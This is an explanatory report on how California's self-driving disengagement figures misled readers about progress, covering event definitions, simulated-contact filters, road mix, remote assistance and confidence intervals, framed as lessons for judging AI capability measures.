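# Misleading progress metrics in self-driving cars and what they teach about tracking AI capabilities

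## Self-driving tests and the reports California required

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate through traffic without a person controlling it. Universities and carmakers built early versions in the 1980s, and by the early 2010s companies were testing their own on public roads in California. The technology is now an ordinary business in some cities. Waymo, which began as a project inside Google, offered the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

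In the years between, people outside the companies had little information about how close any of them was. But California did make the companies publish how often a car switched from self-driving to human control during tests, which the industry calls a disengagement. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* described these reports as one of the only measures reporters had for judging how well each company's technology worked. Dividing a company's self-driven test miles by its reported disengagements gives miles per disengagement, a single number that seems to rank companies and to show each one improving from year to year.

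### From a safety driver to a public service

Testing on public roads starts with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the road and the system and takes over when needed. California's legislature allowed this in 2012. The first detailed rules, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), took effect on September 16, 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.00*. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted them in full. A company had to show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and it had to test the car first under controlled conditions as close as practicable to those on the roads it would use. Its safety drivers needed three years with a license, ten years without a drunk-driving conviction, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The rules did not limit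 the number of disengagements a company could have.

The next stage is testing with no one in the driver's seat. The DMV began approving applications for driverless testing on April 2, 2018. Each permit came with an operating domain, meaning the roads, places, speeds, hours and weather in which the company may run its cars. These domains vary widely. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), WeRide could test driverless cars in San Jose and Santa Clara, by day, at up to 50 miles per hour, while Waymo could test at any hour and any speed, in rain and fog, across much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. With a safety driver aboard, a company could use any public road in the state. Canary Media reported in 2019 that Waymo had a driverless permit but had not yet run a test under it.

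People can help a self-driving car remotely even when its driver's seat is empty. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, from a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving.

The last stage is deployment, in which a company offers a service to the public outside the testing program. Robotaxis also need approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger transport. A company needs CPUC permission to carry the public even in test cars, and those rides must be free. To charge fares, it needs deployment permits from both the DMV and the CPUC, as the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* sets out. Deployment is on a very different scale from testing. *Waymo's California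 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026.

Before April 2026, California did not require companies to go through the three permit stages in order, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Under the new rules, makers of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before they apply for commercial deployment, as the DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

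### What the companies had to file

Companies had to record data on disengagements from the day they received a testing permit and send the DMV a report by January 1 each year. A company's first report ran from the permit date to November 30 of the following year, so it could cover almost two years of driving. Later reports covered the twelve months from December 1. Because of this schedule, the rules dated from 2014 but no reports came out until the start of 2016. ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* lists the seven companies in that first round: Google, Tesla, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen, and the parts suppliers Bosch and Delphi.

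Not every switch to human control counted. The California Code of Regulations, under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defines a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" in either of two cases:

- it happens "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected", or
- it happens because "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to switch the system off and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle".

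The state later added a third case, for cars with no driver aboard, which applies when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires the system to be switched off. The original two mattered more, and the second of them depends on a judgment. If a safety driver takes the wheel to end a shift, that clearly doesn't count. If the driver takes over because a cyclist is wobbling, it may or may not count, depending on what the company thinks the car would have done next. Even the DMV, in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, described the old requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is much broader than the legal text.

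The later version of the form, California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), has one row for each disengagement, where the company entered the date, the vehicle, who or what initiated it (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger), the kind of road, and a description of the cause. A second part lists each vehicle's total disengagements for the year and its self-driven miles for each month. The 2014 rules had also required companies to report how long drivers took to assume control after an alert, but the later form has no column for this.

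The form has no line for miles per disengagement, so readers did the simple division themselves. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why self-driving cars are still being driven by humans*, Nissan had 106 disengagements in 1,485 miles in the first round of reports, which comes to one every 14 miles.

The reports left out a good deal of driving. Companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They could also leave out driver-assistance systems that need a person's constant supervision, which fall below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation. Nor did they have to report disengagements in cars running under a deployment permit, so driving dropped out of the reports when a company moved it from testing into a public service. Even among the 9 million test miles reported in the year to November 2025, nearly half were driverless, with no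 safety driver in the car to take over.

The DMV warned readers about these problems. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) says the reports offer insight into a company's testing in California but are not meant to compare one company with another or to "reach broad conclusions on technological capabilities". Comparing companies is obviously misleading because they test in different places, but most readers wanted the reports for the second purpose, judging how capable the technology is. The DMV repeated its warning against comparing companies in 2025 and again in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which calls the reports "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

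### The companies, and a timeline

Five companies come up repeatedly in this history.

- Google's self-driving project, renamed Waymo in 2016, drove far more miles than any other company in the first round of reports.
- Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and GM announced the next year that it would stop funding the business.
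- Uber, the ride-hailing company, ran tests of its own, and one of its cars drew intense attention in 2016 by running a red light.
- Tesla sells car owners driver-assistance software that they must supervise, and as of March 2025 the DMV listed it only for testing with a safety driver.
- Aurora, a Silicon Valley company, has been testing self-driving trucks in Texas, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026); California barred heavy trucks from its program until April 2026.

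The dates below come mainly from California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*, the State Assembly's overview and the CPUC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The legislature allows testing on public roads with a driver |
| September 2014 | The DMV's first testing rules take effect, including the duty to report disengagements |
| January 2016 | The first reports, due from seven companies, become public |
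| April 2018 | The DMV starts approving applications for driverless operation |
| June 2022 | The CPUC approves its first permit for a driverless service that charges fares |
| August 2023 | The CPUC lets Cruise and Waymo charge fares in San Francisco |
| October 2023 | A Cruise car drags a pedestrian, and Cruise loses its driverless permits |
| February 2026 | The DMV publishes the reports for the year to November 2025 |
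| April 28, 2026 | The state approves new rules that drop disengagement reports |

The DMV's stated reason for dropping them was that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and it put other measures in their place.

### Five ideas for reading a progress figure

Disengagements are a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for what people want to know. A visitor to a strange town uses a proxy when picking the restaurant with the longest line outside. The length of the line probably depends partly on the food, but it also depends on the size of the dining room and whether a tour bus has just arrived. People wanted to know whether self-driving cars could do without the human, and the available data were counts of human takeovers during tests.

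To interpret a count of events, a reader needs to know its exposure, the amount and kind of activity over which the events occurred. If a retiree who drives two miles to church on Sundays and a courier who drives downtown all day each scrape a bumper once in a year, the courier is probably the more careful driver. Dividing by miles accounts for the amount of driving but not the kind. On California's form, companies gave the type of road for every disengagement but not for the miles, so a reader could not work out a rate for city streets alone. When the first reports came out, Chris Urmson, who directed Google's project, warned that the number of safety-related takeovers might rise as Google moved its cars into denser traffic, worse weather or different times of day (Korosec, 2016, *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents*). The figure could therefore get worse even while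 the cars improved.

An outcome measure, which counts the result that matters in itself, is better where possible. A hospital, for example, can count how many patients catch an infection on the ward instead of relying on a proxy such as how much hand sanitizer its staff use. For cars, an outcome measure might be injury crashes per million miles. But serious outcomes are rare, so measuring them takes a lot of driving, which a company early in its testing has not yet done. This is a large part of why people use proxies instead, and it is a good reason.

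Researchers usually measure progress in artificial intelligence by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark is much like the written test for a driver's license. Everyone answers similar questions marked the same way, so the scores are comparable, but a perfect score doesn't show whether the person can merge onto a freeway.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. If a call center pays its staff for keeping calls short, the calls will get shorter, and some will end before the customer's problem is solved. A company could likewise improve its disengagement figure without lying, by choosing easier roads. Google seems to have seen the danger early. "Our objective is not to minimize disengagements," it said in a statement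 that Consumer Watchdog reproduced with the first round of results; the aim was to gather as much data as possible while operating safely. That is a sensible way to run a test program, and it means that Google's engineers were not trying to improve the number outsiders used to judge them.

Proxies are still useful despite these problems. A long line is some evidence about a restaurant, and a car that needs a human to take over every mile is surely not ready to drive alone. Less extreme figures are harder to interpret, which matters when they are improving and someone wants to invest, regulate or sound an alarm because of them. What should that person check before treating such a figure as a sign that a system is close to being deployed or dangerous?

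## Find out which events are counted

The first thing to check is what had to happen for an event to be counted. Google's December 2015 report is good for practice because Google gave several counts for the same cars and miles.

### Four figures from one fleet

Between September 2014 and November 2015, Google's test cars drove themselves for 424,331 miles on California's public roads. They switched to manual control many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and Google reported 341 of those switches to the state. In 272 of them, the software had detected a failure and signalled the safety driver to take over immediately. In the other 69, the safety driver took over without a prompt, and Google decided afterwards that safety had required it. Engineers then simulated what would have happened in each of the 69 cases if the driver had not taken over. In 13 of the simulations,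 the car made contact with something.

A reader could divide the miles by any of these counts, as the table does. Its last column shows how far each rate had fallen a year later. The data for those changes come from Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), filed under the project's new name, and Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (2017), which gives the number of simulated contacts for both periods.

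| Event | Number, 2014–15 | Miles per event | Fall in events per mile by the 2016 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reportable disengagement | 341 | 1,244 | 75% |
| Failure detected by the software | 272 | 1,560 | 89% |
| Takeover judged necessary for safety | 69 | 6,150 | 19% |
| Takeover with a simulated contact | 13 | 32,641 | 54% |

The largest figure is 26 times the smallest, and all four are correct. Including the routine switches would widen the range. Google gave no exact total for those, but if there were 5,000 over the whole period, the cars went back to manual control every 85 miles.

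The choice of event also changes how fast the cars seem to have improved. Someone who followed detected failures would have thought the problem nearly solved by the end of 2016, even though safety takeovers had changed little.

Both series can be calculated from Google's monthly tables in the first report, and they had already diverged there. Miles per detected failure rose almost sevenfold over the year, from 785 to 5,318, which is too large a rise to be luck. Miles per safety takeover peaked near 9,300 in the second quarter of 2015 and fell to about 6,000 by the end. Some of that fall may be luck, because there were only 69 safety takeovers in all. A typical three months had about 14, and a count that small can easily vary by four in either direction by chance.

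The split probably exists because the two kinds of event have different causes. According to Waymo, the software mainly detected lost communication between the main and backup systems (a broken wire, for example), odd readings from the sensors that track position and acceleration, and irregularities in steering and braking. Engineers know a lot about making these parts reliable, and Waymo also chose how sensitive the alarms would be. In the 2016 list, safety drivers more often took over because the car made an unwanted maneuver, misperceived its surroundings or wrongly predicted what another road user would do.

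Waymo's overall rate fell from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per thousand miles between the two reports, and about 95% of that drop (0.57 of 0.60) came from fewer detected failures. These may not have been the failures that kept the cars from operating without a driver. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told Harris he'd want to know whether Waymo's system could handle them on its own, such as by pulling over. If it could, a detected failure would delay a passenger. Failing to yield to a cyclist is more serious, and the rate of that sort of mistake had barely changed.

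### How a takeover was replayed

The count of 69 depended on a filter. Google's drivers took over far more often than that, and the company used a simulator to help decide which takeovers to report. The fullest account of the method is by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, who worked at Waymo and applied a later version of it to driving around Phoenix in 2019. It goes roughly like this:

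1. The safety driver takes over, and the car keeps its recording of the moments before and after.
2. Engineers give the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover. The self-driving software, in the version the car was running that day, carries on from there with the recorded sensor data, as if nobody had touched the controls.
3. The simulator compares the car's imagined path with the paths that other road users actually took. If they never overlap, there is no contact.
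4. If they do overlap, the simulator discards the other road user's recorded path and substitutes a model of how a person would have reacted, with a realistic response time and limits on braking and swerving.
5. If the paths still overlap, the engineers record a simulated contact and estimate how severe it would have been.

There is a good reason for the fourth step, though it may look like a way of explaining collisions away. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows down for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. Its safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind, which had no reason to brake in reality, runs into it. If the car had kept slowing on the road, the driver behind would probably have braked.

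Google's California reports also counted the other 56 takeovers, because a simulated contact was not required. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) attributes these to issues such as perceiving traffic lights properly, yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, and traffic violations. According to Waymo, the simulator could also create thousands of variations on an event by slightly changing the vehicles' timing, speeds and angles, so that a lucky near miss was not classed as safe.

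There are good reasons to use a filter of this kind. As Waymo pointed out, the DMV had written its definition so that companies would not report "each common or routine disengagement". Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt, or even just to make the ride smoother. If all those takeovers had counted, the easiest way to improve the figure would have been to tell the drivers to wait longer, which nobody should want. The simulation also starts from a real situation and runs for only a few seconds, so there is less room for error than in a wholly invented scenario.

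But the filter removes nearly every event, so the result depends heavily on it. Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of self-driving as a disengagement. In 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in Phoenix, they found 29 simulated contacts, and more than 99.9% of disengagements had no simulated contact. That implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles, compared with one simulated contact every 210,000 miles. In California that same year, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. The roads were different, so the comparison is loose, but the published California figure was probably dozens of times better than a count of every switch would have been.

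Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive" and expect that future models may give different outcomes. Their simulated people always respond the same way to a given situation, but real drivers vary, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a collision.

Outsiders could not check any of this. The models of human behavior were proprietary. For each takeover that Waymo reported in 2016, the public got one line with the month, the type of road and a phrase such as "Disengage for a perception discrepancy". The takeovers that Waymo judged unnecessary did not appear at all. Consumer Watchdog's *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel* called on Google to publish any video of the incidents, which would at least have let other engineers judge a sample for themselves. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*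 (Ward, 2024) reports that researchers who later tried to build virtual tests from the state's reports found that many entries had too little information to reconstruct what had happened. Nobody outside the company could have told if Google had misused the filter, though none of this shows that it did.

### Other companies counted differently

Comparing companies is close to meaningless when only some of them filter the events they report. In 2016 Bosch reported over 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles, about three every two miles, while Waymo reported about one every 5,000 miles. Harris warned that this did not make Waymo's cars thousands of times safer, since every company had its own way of counting. In a study of safety arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) noted that some companies chose not to report manual takeovers they considered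 unnecessary. The companies' different practices could also make the data incomparable from one year to the next.

Readers could not reliably use the stated causes to pick out similar events from each company's list, because the state let companies describe causes in their own words. In the 2019 reports, Mercedes-Benz blamed sun glare, WeRide small debris in the road, and Nullmax "too big rain", while Waymo used broad categories such as failure to detect an object correctly. Glare is a condition outside the car, and failure to detect an object can result from it, so two companies could file identical incidents under different headings.

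Ward ran into this problem when he used software to sort all 6,584 disengagements in the 2023 reports by their wording. The reports contained only 312 different descriptions, because each company generally filled in its own template. More than half of the disengagements landed in a single group, and companies attributed 1,926 of those to the car predicting something wrongly and then planning a poor path. Ward took this as a sign that the industry needs better motion planning. That may be true, but if one company with many disengagements pastes in the same sentence each time, the groups will reflect who wrote the entries as much as what went wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues add that even a label written in good faith may name the wrong part. A car can plan a bad route because its planning software is faulty or because a sensor gave that software bad data, and the state's records don't show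 which.

### The safety driver affects the figure too

Even if everyone used the same definition, the count would depend on the driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue for this reason that the disengagement rate is not an indicator of safety. A driver who lacks confidence in the car takes over when it would have coped. A driver can also miss a danger that the car has missed, and if nothing happens, nobody records it. The frequency of both errors changes as the technology matures. A driver whose car rarely needs help probably trusts it more and pays less attention, and so becomes less likely to step in when needed.

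Miles per takeover can rise because a driver comes to trust the car, even if the car hasn't improved. Suppose a car gets into 10 dangerous situations in 10,000 miles. A wary driver catches nine of them and also takes over 11 times without need, which makes 20 takeovers, or 500 miles per takeover. A year later, the car gets into dangerous situations just as often, but the driver trusts it more. Over another 10,000 miles, the driver catches only seven of the 10 and takes over needlessly three times, which makes 10 takeovers, or 1,000 miles per takeover. Miles per takeover have doubled, even though the driver now misses three dangerous situations instead of one.

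Google's filter has the advantage of removing needless takeovers, but engineers can replay only the takeovers that happened. A perfect filter would leave nine takeovers in the first year of the example and seven in the second. The figure would still improve, from 1,111 miles to 1,429, because the driver had become worse at the job.

It is hard to say how large this effect was on California's roads. Dixit and colleagues found that, in the first round of reports, drivers took over more often in months when the cars themselves failed more often, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). They thought drivers who kept seeing the system fail trusted it less. They also found that drivers reacted more slowly to alerts as test miles accumulated, which would fit with growing trust. The first result is weak evidence, though, because only Google and Mercedes-Benz separated the two kinds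 of disengagement, their rates differed by a factor of hundreds, and immature software would raise both counts whatever the drivers felt. Google had also used the simulator to screen out takeovers where the driver was merely nervous.

Later studies that Ward reviews had similar findings. One, covering reports up to 2020, found that test drivers had started 80% of disengagements, some because a maneuver made them uncomfortable and some as a precaution because they did not trust the car enough. Another found that automatic disengagements became rarer with experience while manual ones stayed frequent, much as in Google's first report. Ward attributes this to a lasting lack of trust. It could equally mean that the cars' judgment in traffic improved more slowly than their hardware, and the reports don't include enough information to show which explanation is right.

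Zhao and colleagues think the data have some value, because many disengagements are near misses that engineers can learn from, and the trend helps a company plan its testing. But they object to using the rate as evidence of safety, which could also tempt companies to improve the rate instead of safety. To use it that way, a company would first have to remove the needless takeovers, find the dangers that everyone missed, and show how its drivers' vigilance had changed. They think better monitoring and analysis of logs might make it possible to remove the needless takeovers.

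### Help that never entered the count

If a car requests guidance from a remote assistant on how to get around a delivery truck, the self-driving system stays on throughout, so there is no disengagement to report. Leaving out these requests mattered little while every car had a safety driver. Once the driver's seat was empty, remote assistance became the main way for people to help.

The public learned how common remote assistance was at Cruise in November 2023, weeks after the company lost its driverless permits. The New York Times reported that workers intervened to assist its cars every 2.5 to five miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle (quoted on the mailing list of the Italian research center Nexa, 2023). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, responded that remote staff were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time in complex urban environments, and that reducing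 this further would save little money. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) reports that a spokesperson put the rate at one session every four to five miles and explained that cars often send a request before it is clear that they need help.

The staffing figures also counted different things. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The Times' figure of 1.5 workers per car covered the whole operations staff, while Cruise's covered only the people advising cars. Cruise's own numbers are consistent with each other. If each car needs help 2–4% of the time, 15 to 20 cars will keep one assistant busy for 30% to 80% of a shift.

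A remote assistance session every four or five miles is less serious than a safety takeover that often, because a safety driver may have only a second to prevent a crash, while a remote assistant usually advises a car that has slowed down or stopped. But Cruise's cars plainly could not do without people, and readers of its disengagement reports would not have known that.

More has come out about Waymo since then, but not the most useful number, which is how often its remote staff help. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this number, and all seven refused to give it, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The trucking company Aurora (2026) answered that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that such numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading", because companies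 have no standard way of counting them. The history of disengagements makes this a fair objection, but it is a reason to agree on a common definition rather than to withhold the numbers. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. Half the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo has one agent on duty for every 43 cars, which looks much leaner than Cruise's one for every 15 to 20, though some of Waymo's cars will be parked or charging.

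We can infer little from Waymo's staffing about how often its cars ask for help. Seventy agents are on duty at all times, which comes to 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles the cars drive. If each request takes 30 seconds, Waymo's published numbers are consistent with a request about every six miles, which would keep the agents busy half the time, or every 57 miles, which would keep them busy 5% of the time.

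In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but it withheld the rate. It said the raw number was "not material" to understanding how well the system performs, because the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Some requests are only for someone to check whether the car is clean or occupied. Waymo also cited a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's practices followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. Waymo did not say that the auditors had assessed how often the cars need help.

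These are reasonable grounds for not treating every request as a failure, but the advice can affect safety. Waymo says its cars can reject bad suggestions, yet according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that one of them illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey had asked how often the cars start a session and what share of sessions end with a person changing the car's driving plan, but Waymo withheld both numbers as confidential. The second number would have left out the cleanliness checks and the questions that the car answers for itself.

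## Find out which miles are counted, and how many

A company can define its events clearly and still publish a misleading rate, because the rate also depends on where and when its cars drive. Waymo (2026) contrasts a highway commute on a Tuesday morning with a drive through downtown nightlife at 2 a.m. on a weekend. Brad Templeton's 4brad post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* gives rough American figures for human drivers of one death per 80 million miles overall, but one per 180 million on highways. A driver who switched from a typical mix of roads to highways alone would more than halve their risk per mile without driving any better.

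### Better cars with a worse figure

A hypothetical fleet drives 100,000 miles a year, partly on quiet suburban roads and partly downtown. After the first year, its engineers make the cars twice as good on both kinds of road, and the company sends most of the cars downtown.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Easy miles | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Miles per event on easy roads | 10,000 | 20,000 |
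| Events on easy roads | 9 | 1 |
| Hard miles | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Miles per event on hard roads | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Events on hard roads | 10 | 40 |
| **Miles per event overall** | **5,263** | **2,439** |

The cars improved everywhere, yet the headline figure fell by more than half because most of the miles in year two were hard. The figure could also have risen without any improvement in the cars. If the company had left the cars unchanged but pulled them all out of downtown, the fleet would have had 10 events in 100,000 miles, and the figure would have nearly doubled to 10,000 miles per event.

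Anyone with the full table can correct for this by applying year two's rates to year one's mix of roads. That gives 4.5 events on easy roads and 5 on hard ones, or one event every 10,526 miles, exactly twice the distance in year one. Statisticians call this standardization. It requires the miles driven on each kind of road, which the California Code of Regulations did not make companies report.

Companies had reasons to choose both harder and easier miles. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* points out that quiet suburbs, where most people drive their own cars, offer little business for a taxi service. The customers are in city centers, at airports and on college campuses, which are chaotic places to drive. A company that wants to sell rides will eventually have to take on these harder miles, and its figure may drop when it does. But according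 to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, complained that the state's reports were pushing companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places.

Companies also change their vehicles. When Waymo's disengagement rate worsened in 2021, the company had both introduced a new car and moved much of its testing into San Francisco. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* noted that outsiders could not separate the two effects.

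### Driving that the reports left out

Claims Journal (2020) called the California figures a "selective snapshot". The driving that companies could leave out was often substantial:

- In early 2017 Uber was testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which required no such reports, as Harris noted. Argo AI, a company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, was testing in five American cities, including Pittsburgh, Washington and Miami, according to IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022).
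- Honda and Volkswagen both held California permits in 2016 but drove no self-driven miles on the state's public roads, preferring private courses or other states.
- By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times its distance on real roads, according to Zhao and colleagues.

A company's row in the table could therefore cover only a minor part of its testing. Argo AI ranked fifth in 2020 with about 10,500 miles per disengagement, but it drove only 21,037 miles and had two disengagements, according to figures in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). That year 29 companies reported test driving, and another 34 with permits reported none, so they had no row in the table.

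The statewide total is hard to interpret for the same reason. It fell from over 9 million miles to 4.5 million in the year to November 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and was back above 9 million a year later. These figures don't establish a slump and recovery, because Cruise had lost its driverless permits just before the low year began, and the total never included miles from the growing public services.

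### Tesla's 562 miles

Tesla reported no disengagements in the first round. Harris observed that either Tesla had not tested on California's public roads or its cars were flawless. In 2016 Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, about one every three miles. Nearly all happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.

Tesla's next entry was for 2019, when it reported 12.2 miles and no disengagements. According to Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*, this was a single demonstration run around the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Tesla has reported nothing since. Aaj TV's *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits* (2026), a Reuters story, puts Tesla's total since 2016 at 562 miles, compared with more than 13 million test miles for Waymo between 2014 and 2023.

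Tesla collected plenty of data in these years. In its letter to the DMV about the 2019 run, it said that it relied heavily on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, where experimental features ran in the background without controlling anything. Many customers later used its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads. Tesla did not report those miles because, it told the DMV, the software did not make a car autonomous. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) describes the letters.

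That was true, since the driver had to supervise constantly, but so did the safety drivers in almost every other company's test cars. Templeton argued on 4brad that the exemption for driver-assistance systems was never meant to cover any vehicle with a person watching it. The DMV had made Uber back down when it claimed the same exemption, reasoning that what matters is the kind of system a company is trying to build. From videos and his own use of the software, Templeton guessed that Tesla's miles per intervention would be among the worse figures in the table. He added that nobody could tell which of its customers' interventions were necessary.

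So the tables gave Tesla a terrible score in one year, a perfect score in another and usually no score, and none of these helped much in judging its software. Tesla has since begun publishing its own totals, which also need checking. In early September 2026 it announced 1 million unsupervised robotaxi miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Three months later it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. According to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, it did not make clear whether these included supervised rides or testing before the service opened.

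The jump could come from real growth or from a broader definition of which miles count, and you can't tell which from the totals alone. Tesla's fleet has about 1,300 cars by one crowd-sourced count. That many cars could cover 9 million miles in three months if each drove about 77 miles a day, which is easy for a taxi. California's reports would not have shown the cause either, because most of the cars are in Texas and Florida.

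### One disengagement in 50,000 miles

AutoX, a Chinese company, led California's table for 2021. Its cars drove 50,108 miles with one reported disengagement, according to 42how's *Waymo drops out of top five, isn't that a big blow?*. IDTechEx pointed out that one more disengagement would have halved AutoX's miles per disengagement. For Cruise, which drove 876,000 miles, one more would have lowered it from about 41,700 to 39,800.

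A range shows the problem better than a single figure. If AutoX's cars needed a reportable takeover every 9,000 miles on average, the company would expect between five and six over 50,108 miles, and it would see one or none only about 2.5% of the time. If they needed one every 2 million miles, it would see one or more in that distance only about 2.5% of the time. The rates between these two limits are those that fit the data reasonably well, and statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval. The table gives the same calculation for the three leading companies.

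| Company, 2021 | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoX | 50,108 | 1 | 50,108 | 9,000 to 2 million |
| Cruise | 876,000 | 21 | 41,700 | 27,000 to 67,000 |
| DiDi | 41,000 | 1 | 41,000 | 7,400 to 1.6 million |

AutoX's cars may have been several times worse than Cruise's or dozens of times better. The ranges are also valid only if every company counted the same events on similar roads, which they did not. AutoX was not testing in downtown San Francisco, and only seven of its 44 registered cars in California drove. It was running 1,000 robotaxis in China and had opened a driverless service to the public in Shenzhen, so its California record was weak evidence about the company.

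Trends based on so few events are no more reliable. AutoX had reported two disengagements in 40,734 miles the year before, so its miles per disengagement rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level. If its cars had not improved and the three disengagements over the two years had fallen at random across the miles driven, at least two would have fallen in the first year 42% of the time. DiDi's miles per disengagement rose about eightfold, from two disengagements in 10,401 miles to one in 41,000. That is less likely to happen by chance, but at least two of the three would still fall in the first year about 11% of the time.

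### What a clean record can show

With no events, miles per event is infinite, which is not a sensible estimate. A shortcut called the rule of three instead gives an upper limit on the event rate. After *n* miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than 3 per *n* miles.

It comes from asking how high a car's event rate could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of a clean run. If the chance of an event in any mile is *r*, the chance of getting through *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) for small *r*. This falls to 5% when *rn* is 2.996, or roughly 3, so a car with a rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without an event.

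Tesla's 12.2 perfect miles, for example, rule out little more than a takeover every four miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025.

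Even 275 million miles wouldn't show that the cars were safer than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to support stronger claims, and to support the same claims about injuries and crashes.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to show a rate no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
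| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to detect a 20% improvement on it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

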